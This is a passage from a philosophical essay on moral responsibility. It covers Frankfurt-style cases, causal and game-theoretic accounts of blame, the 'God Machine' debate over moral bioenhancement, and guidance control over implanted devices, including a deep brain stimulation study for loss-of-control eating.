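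Black did adopt his strategy, so both halves are true, and Black counts as a cause of the death alongside Jones. The same equation describes two assassins whose bullets hit the victim at the same moment, so it does not distinguish an intervener who waits from one who shoots. Braham and van Hees concede that their definition does not handle conditional strategies like Black's, but say this does not matter when the question is about Jones. Beckers does not accept this defence. He also doubts that a strategy can be a cause, since most philosophers think causes are events, omissions or properties of events.

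Beckers's result supports only part of what Fischer and Ravizza claim. He assumes that the agent has control, and suggests that an AI system controls whatever it does by running its program correctly. A man who poisoned Smith under an irresistible compulsion would fit the same equations as Jones. To tell the two men apart, we would have to look at the process that led to the poisoning, which the model represents only by its result.

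Beckers has since changed his definition of causation. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), he asks why we should care what would have happened without a backup when there was one. He answers that our model may be only the simplest one that fits the evidence, so we should also consider models with some of its connections removed. In a version of the bottle story where Billy throws too but Suzy's rock arrives first, he removes the connection between Billy's rock and the shattering. In the simplified model, the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits it, and may or may not shatter otherwise. Her throw is a cause because, in this model, the bottle might not have shattered without it. He reports that the new definition gives almost the same results as his earlier one, so the revision probably doesn't change the result for Jones.

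### Backups and switches

The three-variable model has a more serious problem. In an example from Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track when it would otherwise have taken the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives at the same time as it would have on the left-hand track. Let H be the engineer's flipping the switch, M the train's taking the left-hand track, and O its arrival. The equations and values are the same as in Sally's case, but most philosophers deny that flipping the switch caused the train to arrive.

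*Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers 2026) explains that the usual model of early preemption has another variable for the backup's readiness. In Sally's case, we can let A represent whether the instructor is there and ready to intervene, so that M = A and not-H. The simple model of the switch has no counterpart to A. Adding A also lets us represent Frankfurt's comparison with a world with no intervener. If A and H are both 0, the car does not go right.

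Theorists disagree about which model suits the switch, and some have proposed models with more variables. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, whose definitions of causation Beckers criticises, first separated switches from backups by their structure. Later they relied partly on whether the backup was "deviant", for instance because it violated a moral norm. Beckers tests the later approach with two stories. In the first, from Christopher Hitchcock, a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. In the second, a trainee surgeon saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate. The stories have the same structure, and the trainee seems to cause the outcome in both. But on the later definitions, the trainee surgeon does not cause the patient's survival, because the supervising surgeon is doing what he ought to do.

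These definitions would give an odd result for Keith Wyma's bicycle ride. Because his father was right to stand ready to catch him, the boy's riding would not count as a cause of the bicycle's staying up. It would count if a villain had stood ready to keep the bicycle upright for some wicked purpose. A person's part in an outcome would then depend on whether the idle intervener means well, so the definitions are not much help in deciding what the person controlled.

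The choice of variables also affects the result in the case of John and the sharks. Suppose the model has a variable for the sharks' attack. They didn't attack, so on Halpern's definition we may hold that fixed while we imagine John jumping in, and the child is saved. John's staying on the beach then counts as a cause of the child's not being saved, whether the sharks are free or in a pen. If we instead treat free sharks as part of the background, with no variable for their attack, nothing John does makes a difference to whether the child is saved. A causal model can therefore represent the difference Fischer and Ravizza see between free and penned sharks, but it can't justify that distinction.

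### How much blame?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation as only one part of moral responsibility. They also define a degree of blameworthiness, which depends on what the person could expect before acting. For a given act and alternative, it is

(probability of the outcome given the act − its probability given the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

If either difference is negative, it counts as zero. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and a larger N gives less weight to costs. A person's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure for any alternative. The cost term accounts for cases like Bob's, where he could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. We don't usually blame Bob, even though his choice determined whether Tom lived.

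Suppose that Jones's poison is certain to kill Smith and that Jones would lose nothing by not using it. If the probability that Black would step in and succeed is *p*, Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 1 − *p*. It is 1 if Jones has no idea that Black exists, 0.1 if he thinks Black would succeed nine times in ten, and 0 if he is certain of it. Frankfurt's Jones is usually ignorant of Black, so he can be fully blameworthy on this definition. However, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not always use the person's own beliefs. They would judge a drunk driver who thinks an accident unlikely by the probability he ought to have assigned. By that standard, an ignorant Jones would be less blameworthy only if he should have known about Black.

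They find it reasonable that Jones gets a blame score of zero if he is certain that Black would intervene. They compare him with someone who votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway. If the army were certain to succeed, the voter would not be to blame for the result, though they doubt anyone could be certain of this in practice. They can still say that Jones caused Smith's death and intended it.

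Beckers disagrees. He imagines a firing squad whose members are all certain that the others will shoot. None of them thinks that holding fire would make the prisoner's death less likely, so on a test that looks only at the probability of the outcome, nobody is responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable and notes that Fischer and Ravizza reach the same conclusion about someone who launches a missile knowing that the bombing will happen anyway. He proposes that a person who causes an outcome is responsible for it if they believed either of the following:

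- Another act would have made the outcome less likely.
- Another act would have left the outcome equally likely but made them less likely to be its cause.

If Jones knows all about Black, he is responsible under the second condition. Smith would have died even if Jones had put the poison away, but putting it away would not have caused the death.

Beckers gives priority to the probability of the outcome because people could otherwise escape responsibility by making harm more certain. In one example, an assassin thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a colleague will turn on a switch that sets off a bomb. Turning on his own switch would make the explosion certain, but because of the wiring it would reduce the chance that his choice is the cause from 60 to 40 per cent. He turns it on, the colleague leaves the other switch off, and the bomb explodes. It would be absurd to excuse the assassin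 on the grounds that he had minimised his chance of being the cause.

### Responsibility as having had a strategy

Game-theoretic accounts base responsibility on what each agent could have ensured. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, represent a decision as a tree. At each point, the agents' actions determine which branch comes next, until the process ends in Yes or No. An agent is responsible for the result if, at some point on the path taken, they had a strategy that would have guaranteed the opposite result whatever everyone else did.

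We find these points by working backwards from the ends of the tree. An agent can guarantee No from any end marked No. They can also guarantee it from an earlier point if one of their actions there leads only to points from which they can guarantee it. Naumov and Tao apply this to a missile launch that needs the president's order and two officers turning their keys together. If the missiles fly, all three are responsible, because each alone could have prevented the launch. If the president gives the order and an officer doesn't turn the key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because neither officer could have guaranteed a launch. Naumov and Tao call this a responsibility gap.

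They present the definition as a formal version of what they call Frankfurt's principle of alternative possibilities. The definition does resemble that principle, but Frankfurt stated the principle in order to reject it. Because the definition assumes what Frankfurt-style cases call into question, it can't be used as evidence against those cases.

Sometimes the definition gives a sensible result for whoever moves last. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe a dance team that must include a woman and a man wearing the same colour. Bob picks red, Charles picks blue, and Ann, who has seen both costumes, picks white. Only Ann could have guaranteed a match, so she alone is responsible when the judges disqualify the team.

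The verdicts are more surprising when an overseer moves after the person decides. If the instructor can only force the car to go right, and Sally decides to go right, nobody is responsible for the turn, because Sally could not have guaranteed a different direction and the instructor cannot stop a right turn. Jiang and Naumov find the same pattern in clemency decisions, where a prisoner escapes execution only if a board and then the governor support it. If the board refuses, nobody is responsible for the execution, because the board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival and the governor cannot overrule the board.

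Now suppose the instructor has full control and can leave Sally's choice alone or force a turn in either direction. Sally decides to go right and the instructor lets her. The instructor could have guaranteed either direction, so the instructor is what Naumov and Tao call a dictator at that point. Sally could not have guaranteed either one. The instructor is therefore responsible for the turn and Sally is not.

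| Overseer's power | Who causes the outcome (Halpern's definition) | Who is responsible (strategy definition) |
|---|---|---|
| Can force only the outcome the person chose | The person | Nobody |
| Can force either outcome | The person and the overseer | The overseer |

The instructor becomes a cause in the second case because forcing a left turn would have changed the outcome. Sally remains a cause because a different choice by her would also have changed it, holding fixed the instructor's decision to leave her alone. So the causal test picks out the person being overseen in both cases, while the strategy test does not pick out that person in either.

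Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone can see what has happened so far, a decision process has no responsibility gaps exactly when every path through it includes a point at which someone is a dictator. Giving an overseer the power to either ensure or prevent the outcome can close a responsibility gap. But on their definition it also removes the responsibility of the person being overseen, even if the overseer would never have used that power. A driving instructor who sleeps through every lesson has no strategy, whereas one who is awake but resolved never to interfere has the same strategies as one who interferes constantly. The definition is much more useful for identifying who had the final power to decide the outcome than for identifying who steered the car.

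### What an override rate leaves out

One possible measure of an overseer's influence is how often the overseer intervenes. Suppose a dispatcher chooses one of ten routes for each of 1,000 deliveries. She chooses route 1 for 998 of them and route 10 for the other two, but an overseer switches those two to route 1. The override rate is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2 per cent.

Two very different overseers could produce this record. A tolerant one accepts nine of the ten routes and rejects only route 10, while a strict one accepts only route 1, the dispatcher's preferred route. The override rate is the share of her choices that fall on rejected routes. She never chose routes 2 to 9, so whether the overseer would have accepted them doesn't affect the rate. The complete list of her choices and the overseer's interventions would also be the same with either overseer.

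In the 998 deliveries where the overseer did nothing, the causal test gives the same result under both overseers. If we hold the overseer's inaction fixed, a different choice by the dispatcher would have led to a different route. But if we build each overseer's policy into the rules of the game, she had a strategy for avoiding route 1 only under the tolerant overseer, where she could have chosen any of eight others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would give her a degree of blameworthiness of 1 under the tolerant overseer and 0 under the strict one, assuming that she knew the policy, that route 1 was harmful, and that the other routes were harmless and no more costly.

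If she chose among all ten routes with equal probability, the tolerant overseer would override about 100 of 1,000 choices and the strict one about 900. A low override rate in her ordinary work doesn't rule out that the overseer influenced her choices. She may prefer route 1 for her own reasons, or she may have stopped proposing the others because she learned that the overseer would reject them.

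## Is a person free if a machine would block only the worst decisions?

An overseer that rarely overrides people's choices may still have the power to stop many of them. *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) presents an extreme hypothetical case, a computer that monitors everyone alive but intervenes only to prevent the gravest wrongs.

In Savulescu and Persson's story, set in 2050, scientists can modify the neurons of human embryos so that outside equipment can read and alter each neuron's activity. A worldwide network carries the signals to the God Machine, a self-teaching computer that monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions. It can change any of these within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. If someone forms the intention to murder and is bound to act on it, the machine intervenes and the would-be murderer "changes his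 mind". It does nothing about minor lies or infidelity. It rarely intervenes, because biomedical and other treatments have made people so altruistic and fair that they almost never choose to act immorally.

The story is part of a debate about moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical means to make people morally better. Critics object that this would take away people's freedom. Savulescu and Persson answer that even people living under the God Machine can choose to be moral, since the machine doesn't intervene when they do.

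The idea grew out of a simpler case, which Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, repeat from an earlier book and base on Frankfurt's. You weigh the reasons and decide to do the right thing. If you had been in the process of deciding to do something wrong, a "freaky mechanism" in your brain would have irresistibly made you decide to do the right thing instead. Persson and Savulescu think you deserve as much praise as someone without the mechanism, because it stayed idle and you had the same reasons. The three cases compare as follows:

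| | Frankfurt's Black | Freaky mechanism | God Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Jones | One person | Everyone |
| Trigger | Jones is going to decide against what Black wants | The person is deciding to do wrong | Someone is about to decide on a grave wrong, or has just done so |
| Effect if triggered | Jones decides as Black wants | The person decides to do right | The person has a change of mind or forgets the plan |
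| What the person can still do | Only what Black wants | Anything that isn't wrong | Anything that isn't gravely wrong |
| Whose purpose it serves | Black's | Nobody's in particular | That of the society that built it |

The God Machine is much less restrictive than Black. Jones has to do what Black wants one way or another, whereas a woman who visits her aunt under the God Machine could have stayed at home, gone to the cinema or stolen the aunt's purse. She has regulative control over the visit. Her situation resembles Jones's only in that she had to leave her aunt alive.

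Even this depends on when the machine acts. If it waits until just after a decision, the woman could have decided to kill her aunt, though she could not have done it, and this looks like a robust alternative. If it acts earlier, it needs some sign of what she is about to decide, and the prior-sign dilemma returns. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (Pugh, 2017) illustrates the difference with *A Clockwork Orange*, in which aversion therapy makes Alex too nauseous to carry out an attack he has begun to intend. Alex loses freedom of action but keeps freedom of choice. He would lose freedom of choice too if the therapy changed his emotions or motives so that he never decided on violence.

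### The freedom to fall

Savulescu and Persson were partly answering the bioethicist John Harris. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), Harris takes his objection from *Paradise Lost*, where Milton's God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris thinks God could have made falling impossible only by taking away people's freedom. Someone may know what is good and still fail to do it, and Harris thinks virtue depends on this possibility. "There is no virtue in doing what you must," he writes. He would rather improve people through upbringing and education, which give them reasons not to do wrong but leave them able to do it.

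Frankfurt would ask whether the person acts *only* because they must. There may be no virtue in keeping a promise only because a machine would make you keep it, but someone who keeps a promise out of loyalty is not acting for that reason, even if the machine would have forced them to keep it anyway.

Harris has also said that his concern is liberty, not whether people deserve praise. Pugh finds this puzzling, because Harris connects the freedom to fall with virtue and says elsewhere that he is talking about moral responsibility. To resolve this, Pugh interprets Harris as counting people as responsible, in the sense he cares about, only if their choices can make a real difference in the world. Under the God Machine there will be no murder whatever anyone decides, so nobody's decision against murder makes such a difference.

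On this reading, Harris wants people to have regulative control over outcomes. Fischer agrees that such control sometimes matters, as it does for the man who could not have saved the drowning child. But Fischer would ignore an intervention that never took place, so he could still give the woman credit for sparing her aunt. Pugh adds that even if the freedom to fall is valuable, Harris has to explain why it is worth more than the good behaviour that society might gain by giving it up.

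### The locked room and the cancelled passport

In *How to be Good*, Harris compares the freaky mechanism to a locked room, as Fischer does with his own cases. Harris says that you are not free to leave a locked room even if you don't know that the door is locked. Persson and Savulescu accept this but insist that you *stay* freely, because your deliberation could be exactly the same as if the door were open. They add a version in which you have no idea whether the door is locked and could get up to check, but freely choose not to because you want to stay anyway. They think it would be peculiar if the state of a lock you had freely chosen not to check determined whether you also stayed freely.

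Both sides can be right about the locked room, because a person can stay freely without being free to leave. Persson and Savulescu's argument supports the claim that the person who stays is responsible for staying. It doesn't show that the lock takes nothing away, nor do they claim this. They say the freaky mechanism removes both the freedom and the ability to do wrong, and isn't moral enhancement in their sense because it doesn't improve anyone's motives. They also concede that the God Machine goes further than the law, since people can break laws.

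Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, accuses Persson and Savulescu of contradicting themselves. In 2008 they had argued that a single person with a genetically engineered virus might wipe out most of humanity, that only large-scale moral enhancement could ensure this didn't happen, and that safe and effective enhancement should be compulsory. Now they define enhancement as improving people's motives, yet still defend a machine that controls what people do. They reply in *Enharrisment* (2016) that moral enhancement and the God Machine are different things. Moral enhancement need not reduce freedom. The God Machine does reduce it, but might still be worth having, because we must balance freedom against other values such as well-being.

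Harris uses three examples to argue that a person can lose freedom without noticing. In the first, an official has secretly cancelled your passport, but you never try to travel. In the second, a seriously ill person keeps a hoard of painkillers in case life becomes unbearable, and the God Machine has swapped them for sugar pills. In the third, the machine erases Harris's knowledge of Italian while he sleeps, and he dies without ever having needed to speak it.

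That seems right, even though someone has already interfered in these examples, whereas the God Machine has done nothing to people who never plan a murder. A traveller whom border guards have orders to turn back is no freer to leave than one with a cancelled passport. The examples support Harris less on responsibility. If you stay at home because you like it there, you are responsible for staying, even if your passport has been cancelled.

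They also involve freedoms that people have good reason to want. Persson and Savulescu doubt that the freedom to torture a child is worth much, and they quote Ivan Karamazov, in Dostoevsky's novel, who asks why anyone should need to know good and evil if it takes such suffering. Harris complains that the machine would stop people learning from their moral mistakes, but Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion. The review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes a similar view of theirs from 2012, that if the machine does involve a loss, it is "outweighed by the fact that there are no victims" of serious crime.

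### People who know about the machine

Frankfurt's Jones doesn't know that Black is there, but the people in Savulescu and Persson's story know about the God Machine. Young (2020) argues in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* that their knowledge creates problems for the story.

One of his objections is that the story may not make sense on established views about how beliefs, desires and intentions are related. Many philosophers think that nobody can intend to do what they believe to be impossible. You can wish to jump over your house, but you can hardly intend to if you know you can't. On this view, people who know that the machine prevents every murder could not intend to murder anyone, so a machine triggered only by that intention would have nothing to detect.

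Savulescu and Persson could change what triggers the machine. It might detect an intention to *try*, which someone could have if they hoped the machine was faulty. Or it might respond to a strong enough desire to kill, but then it would alter the minds of many people who would never have acted on the desire. Young also considers letting the attacker get as far as confronting the victim. The victim would know that the machine was about to intervene and might feel only the kind of fear people enjoy at a horror film. But he would find out that someone he knows wants to murder him, and Young sees some advantage in stopping the plan earlier.

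Young's other main objection is about praise. In our world, he says, not doing something terrible can deserve praise because people know they could have done it. Under the God Machine they know they couldn't, so they seem unable to praise themselves or anyone else for abstaining.

This objection would not apply to a secret God Machine, or to the freaky mechanism if you didn't know you had it, so it is more an objection to people's awareness of the machine than to its power. It is also stronger as a point about what people can know than about what they deserve. If your neighbour has never attacked you, you can't tell whether he is kind or has merely given up on the idea, and he may not be sure himself, but he may still deserve credit. In practice the loss would be small, because we don't usually praise people for not committing murder, though it would matter most for people who had been strongly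 tempted.

### Praise without alternatives

The American philosopher Susan Wolf argues in *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980) that a person deserves blame for a wrong act only if they could have done the right thing. But someone who does the right thing for the right reasons can deserve praise even if they could not have done otherwise. She later illustrated this with two swimmers who each see a child struggling in the sea and swim out because the child needs help. The first could have stayed on the beach, but the second could not. Wolf sees no reason to think less of the second swimmer, who may have been unable to stay because they understood so well why the child must be saved.

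On Wolf's view, PAP therefore holds for blame but not for praise. This fits the point that Widerker's question, what the person should have done instead, gives no reason to deny a rescuer praise.

We can test Wolf's view on three nephews, each of whom would inherit a fortune if their aunt died. None of them ever triggers the God Machine. Adam loves her, so he wouldn't hurt her. Ben would gladly kill her, but he never starts to plan it because he knows the machine would stop him. Carl doesn't want her dead, but he steals £50 from her purse.

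- Adam could not have killed his aunt, but he treats her well for the right reasons. On Wolf's view he deserves whatever credit is due for that.
- Ben deserves none, because he spares her only on account of the machine. Frankfurt would say the same.
- Carl is to blame for the theft. He could have left the money in the purse, and the machine would not have stopped him from doing so.

Carl's case generalizes to anyone who does wrong while the God Machine is idle. The machine blocks only wrong decisions, so it would not have stopped them from doing something right instead. On Wolf's view, the machine therefore never gives anyone an excuse, and people like Adam still deserve praise. Young might answer that nobody could be sure Adam isn't another Ben. The machine's record would not show which he is, because it has never intervened with either of them.

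Wolf and Fischer agree about the nephews, but they would disagree about a machine that blocked only *good* decisions. John is in that position in the version of Sharks where an intervener would have stopped him from deciding to help. Fischer holds John responsible for not saving the child, but on Wolf's view John is not to blame, because he could not have done the right thing. A defender of Wolf can say that blaming someone, unlike praising them, implies that they should have met a demand. The God Machine does not help us choose between these views, because it never takes away the ability to do right.

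### A master who never interferes

Even if the God Machine left everyone's responsibility intact and nobody missed the freedom to murder, people might still object to being in its power. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, thinks Savulescu and Persson overlook this objection because they treat freedom as a matter of which options a person has, when it is also a relation between people.

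Sparrow relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination. On this account, you are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in your choices, even if they never use it. Pettit's example is a slave whose kind master lets him live as he pleases but could thwart any of his plans at any moment. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly not free. If freedom were only the absence of interference, the slave would be free for as long as the master stayed kind.

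The God Machine changes people's motives only when they are set on doing something terrible, but Sparrow argues that whoever controls it could use the same techniques to change any motive. He concludes that by taking away people's freedom to do terrible things, the machine takes away their freedom altogether.

Pettit's account distinguishes the freaky mechanism from a person who would block the same decisions, because the mechanism, as described, doesn't put anyone in another person's power. Fischer thinks Sally's responsibility doesn't depend on whether an instructor or a faulty steering system would have kept her car on course, but that difference matters a great deal to whether she is subject to somebody else's will.

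Critics of Pettit, such as Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, reply that unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that it makes interference likely. Kramer imagines a giant who could easily enslave his neighbours but has no wish to, and goes to live alone in a cave. Kramer thinks the neighbours are no less free because of the giant if there is practically no chance that he will come back. He and Carter argue that the slave is still unfree, because real slaves usually have to keep their master's goodwill and so can't both do as they like and tell him what they think of him.

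A reliable God Machine would be a little like the giant, since it would almost certainly never interfere with a law-abiding person, so Sparrow's claim that people would lose their freedom altogether seems too strong. But unlike the giant, who lives in a cave and ignores everyone, the God Machine reads every thought, even when it doesn't intervene. Pettit's supporters can also say that a low probability of interference gives people little security if it depends entirely on someone else remaining kind.

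When Harris asked who would regulate the machine, Persson and Savulescu suggested that an elected assembly review it regularly and decide borderline cases. There would be a permanent list of acts to prevent, such as killing innocent people who have not consented, and a permanent list of acts to allow. If members of the assembly began to decide to change either list, the machine would interfere with that decision too.

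For Pettit, power does not dominate people if they jointly control it and can effectively challenge it, and this is how he distinguishes fair laws from a master's orders. Review by an assembly would help on this account, but the assembly could not change the permanent lists. Constitutions also protect some rights from ordinary majorities, but not by changing legislators' minds. A more basic difficulty is that the machine can alter thoughts without anyone noticing, so an assembly that declared itself satisfied with the machine could not be sure that the machine had not caused its satisfaction.

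### Consent and an off switch

Harris compares life under the God Machine to selling yourself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu reject the comparison because the machine restricts so little, and say that living under it is more like accepting a social contract. But the comparison shows a limit of consent, since a person who agrees to be a slave still has a master. Likewise, someone who agrees to a machine they can never leave is in its operators' power from then on.

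Sparrow is less troubled by people using drugs to change their own motives. At worst, he says, an earlier self tyrannises a later one, and within limits people have a right to do this. His example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The God Machine is different if somebody else runs it. People would then need a way out, such as an off switch that each of them controls.

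People who never trigger the device might still lose responsibility, the freedom to choose a grave wrong, or security from another's will. Consent and an off switch affect these losses differently. The table shows whether each loss occurs, assuming that Fischer is right about responsibility and Pettit about security.

| | Responsibility | Freedom to choose a grave wrong | Security from another's will |
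|---|---|---|---|
| Freaky mechanism | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| God Machine without consent or effective checks | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| God Machine with consent but no way out | Kept | Given up | Lost |
| God Machine with a personal off switch | Kept | Kept, with an extra step | Kept, if the switch is secure |

With the switch, Ben could turn the machine off and then kill his aunt. If he knows this and still leaves it on, he has an alternative even by PAP's standards. Young's objection about praise is then much weaker, because people could deserve credit for leaving their machines on. But the switch would not protect Ben from domination, because the operators could use a God Machine to disable it or to change his mind about using it.

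Savulescu and Persson's story also includes the Freedom Lovers, who enrol on a course of moral enhancement. If the course worked, the machine would never need to change their minds. Young questions their reasons for enrolling and doubts that they could be completely free while the machine was running, since it would still block certain choices. Under Pettit's account, they would also remain in the machine's power. An off switch would give them more of what they want than the course.

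The switch would help their potential victims much less. Savulescu and Persson justify the machine by the murders and rapes it prevents, and the people most likely to commit these crimes are also the most likely to switch it off. If the switch took a few days to work, the machine would still stop crimes committed in a rage but not planned ones. A longer delay would protect more potential victims but would keep everyone who asked to be released in the machine's power for longer.

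## When does a decision process that includes a machine belong to the person?

People who could switch off the God Machine but left it running might come to think of it as part of how they make decisions. Fischer and Ravizza's theory bears on whether they would be right, because guidance control requires a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Without the second requirement, a surgeon could install a sensible way of deciding in someone overnight, and we would have to hold that person responsible for whatever it led them to do the next morning.

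On Fischer and Ravizza's account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This has three requirements:

1. They see themselves as an agent, someone whose choices make a difference in the world.
2. They accept that they are a fair target of attitudes such as gratitude and resentment because of what they do.
3. They hold these beliefs on suitable evidence, and not because of brainwashing or a trick.

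Most people come to meet these requirements as they grow up. Ownership therefore depends on a person's past, and two people whose minds are exactly alike today could differ in whether they own their mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such historical properties to sunburn, since a burn that looks the same is sunburn only if the sun caused it. The ownership condition handles many manipulation cases, though Pereboom and others reply that a thorough manipulator could also instil the beliefs that ownership requires.

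Fischer and Ravizza explain that a person takes responsibility for acting from a particular *kind* of mechanism, and so doesn't have to take responsibility afresh for each action (quoted in Rainey, 2022, *Speaker Responsibility for Synthetic Speech Derived from Neural Activity*). Their examples of kinds are practical reasoning, unreflective habit and "direct stimulation of the brain". So someone could own their ordinary deliberation without owning what an electrode makes them do.

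Andrew Eshleman objects that the condition excuses people too easily. A landlord might let his flats fall into ruin and think his tenants' illnesses have nothing to do with him. His refusal to see himself as the source of the harm seems to be part of what makes him guilty, so it would be strange if it excused him.

Fischer and Ravizza defend their condition, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, their defence may succeed. They can at least point out that the landlord long ago took responsibility for his ordinary way of making decisions. He presumably expects thanks when he does someone a favour. If he manages his flats by the same kind of reasoning, he can't disown that reasoning just because the results are embarrassing.

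This doesn't help with someone who has never accepted that other people may resent him. If he also thought that his behaviour merely happened to him, we might agree that he wasn't controlling it. But a gangster could know how effective he is and still think that nobody has the right to blame him. He seems to control what he does as well as anyone. The second requirement is therefore harder to defend than the first.

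### The anti-akrasia chip

Eshleman thinks people can be responsible without having taken responsibility. Ovenden (2018), in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, argues that people can take responsibility for a responsive process and still not guide what they do. (Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting against one's own better judgement.) In his counterexample, someone acts intentionally through a process that meets both of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, but intuitively they don't guide the action.

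A simple story shows the problem. Nora often stays too late at parties, although she knows she will regret it. She gets a chip that detects what she judges best and, if her will fails, gives her the intention to do it. She understands how the chip works and accepts praise and blame for what she does with its help. At eleven o'clock she judges that she ought to go home but can't bring herself to leave. The chip switches on, and she gets her coat and goes.

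Nora's decision process responds to reasons better than most people's. If a friend had needed her to stay, she would have judged that she ought to stay, and the chip would have kept her there. But she doesn't seem to have guided her departure, because the chip did the hard part, which was overcoming her reluctance to leave.

Cases like this mainly challenge the ownership condition. The process responds to reasons, so if Nora isn't guiding her action, that seems to be because the process isn't hers in the right way. Her beliefs about herself are not enough to make it hers.

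Ovenden assumes that having guidance control means actually guiding an action. One way to defend Fischer and Ravizza is to reject this assumption and treat "guidance control" as a technical term for whatever control responsibility requires. But the theory would then lose some of its appeal, since the example of Sally persuades us partly because she clearly guides her car.

One could also say that Nora guides her departure by arranging it in advance, like someone who gives a friend her car keys before drinking. That would explain why she deserves credit for getting home. However, it bases her responsibility on the earlier decision, and it is still hard to say that she was guiding her departure at eleven o'clock.

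A better answer may be to change the account of responsiveness. Nora recognises the reason to leave, but the chip reacts to it. Fischer and Ravizza require only that the mechanism as a whole be receptive and reactive, so they could add that the person must both recognise the reason and react to it. They would then have to explain how the chip differs from other kinds of help. If a drug made Nora less reluctant, she would still have to form the intention to leave, whereas the chip supplies that intention. Some devices will fall between the drug and the chip.

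### Is the device part of the mechanism?

Nora's process counts as responsive only if the chip is part of it. In Fischer and Ravizza's test, we hold the actual mechanism fixed and leave out interveners, so we can't apply the test until we know whether a device is part of the mechanism or an intervener.

Suppose Omar has an implant that makes him decline dessert if he begins to decide to accept it. Tonight his host offers him cake. Omar is full and declines on his own, so the implant stays idle. To test the mechanism behind his decision, we imagine that the host had baked the cake for Omar's birthday, which he would consider a good enough reason to have a slice.

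| | Implant left out | Implant held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Omar is simply full | Declines | Declines |
| The cake is for his birthday | Accepts | Declines |
| Guidance control over declining? | Yes | No |

If we hold the implant fixed, no other reason would get him to accept either. The two columns describe the same evening, and the verdict depends entirely on how we classify the implant.

Leaving out anything that did nothing would correctly exclude Black, but it would also exclude some of a person's own capacities. A woman walking calmly along a cliff path may have a fear of heights that would stop her if she went too near the edge. We would normally count that fear as part of how she decides where to walk, even if she never feels it. We also can't go by whether something is inside the person's head, because Black's device is inside Jones's.

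Perhaps a device is part of the mechanism if the person has taken responsibility for it. But this has the odd result that Omar would lose guidance control over declining the cake by accepting the implant as his own, even though the implant played no part in that choice. If he chose the implant and regards it as his own, we hold it fixed, and he lacks guidance control. He has guidance control if somebody implanted it secretly, because we then leave it out.

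Fischer and Ravizza could avoid this result by saying that Omar has two mechanisms. Since they count direct stimulation of the brain as a separate kind of mechanism, they can say that he declines through practical reasoning when the implant is idle and through stimulation when it acts. He might own both, but we would test only the one that operated. This reply works for Omar because his implant either takes over or does nothing. The reply is harder to apply to a device that influences someone's reasoning throughout the day.

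### An implant for loss-of-control eating

In *Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating*, Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues (2022) tested a real device of this sort in two women with binge eating disorder and severe obesity. Both women had lost a lot of weight after gastric bypass surgery in 2005 but had regained nearly all of it, and both reported repeated episodes in which they felt unable to stop eating.

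Surgeons placed electrodes on both sides of the brain in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards. They connected the electrodes to a stimulator that American regulators had already approved for epilepsy, where it detects abnormal brain activity and responds with short bursts of current.

For the first six months, the researchers mainly recorded brain activity. In the laboratory, they provoked a low mood in each woman and then offered her a 5,000-calorie buffet of her favourite foods. When the women felt out of control, slow electrical activity in the left nucleus accumbens increased in the two seconds before a bite, but it did not increase in the same way before bites of an ordinary meal. At home, the women swiped a magnet over the device when they had a craving and were about to eat, and again when they felt relaxed. These recordings also linked slow activity to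 cravings, though less consistently on the second woman's right side.

The researchers then programmed the device to respond to this activity. It compares the latest two seconds with the average of the past two minutes. If activity on both sides of the brain exceeds that average by a set margin, it delivers two five-second bursts of stimulation. This happened about 400 times a day. The results after six months were as follows:

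| | First participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|
| Age at enrolment | 45 | 56 |
| Fall in frequency of loss-of-control eating | 80% | 87% |
| Weight lost | 5.9 kg (4.5%) | 8.2 kg (5.8%) |
| Binge eating disorder | Much less severe | No longer met the criteria |

Neither woman had a serious adverse event. Both said they felt more in control of their eating and made healthier choices, although the researchers had not put them on a diet. *Aberrant impulse control circuitry in obesity* (Barbosa et al., 2022) describes a participant, probably one of the same two women, whose episodes of uncontrolled eating fell from an average of 12 a week to five over three months of stimulation. She reported feeling more in control within a day.

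These results are encouraging but weak evidence that the treatment works, because there was no comparison group and the women knew they were receiving stimulation for most of the treatment period. The *Proceedings of the Eighth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* (2021) describe a trial planned for only six participants and meant mainly to test whether the approach was feasible.

The device is very unlike an idle intervener. It fired about 2,800 times a week, whereas the women reported roughly four or five episodes of loss-of-control eating a week when they joined the study, so most of the bursts must have come when no binge was about to happen. Shivacharan and colleagues acknowledge that the signal was not always specific to craving. They also had to restrict stimulation to between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., because similar activity occurs during sleep.

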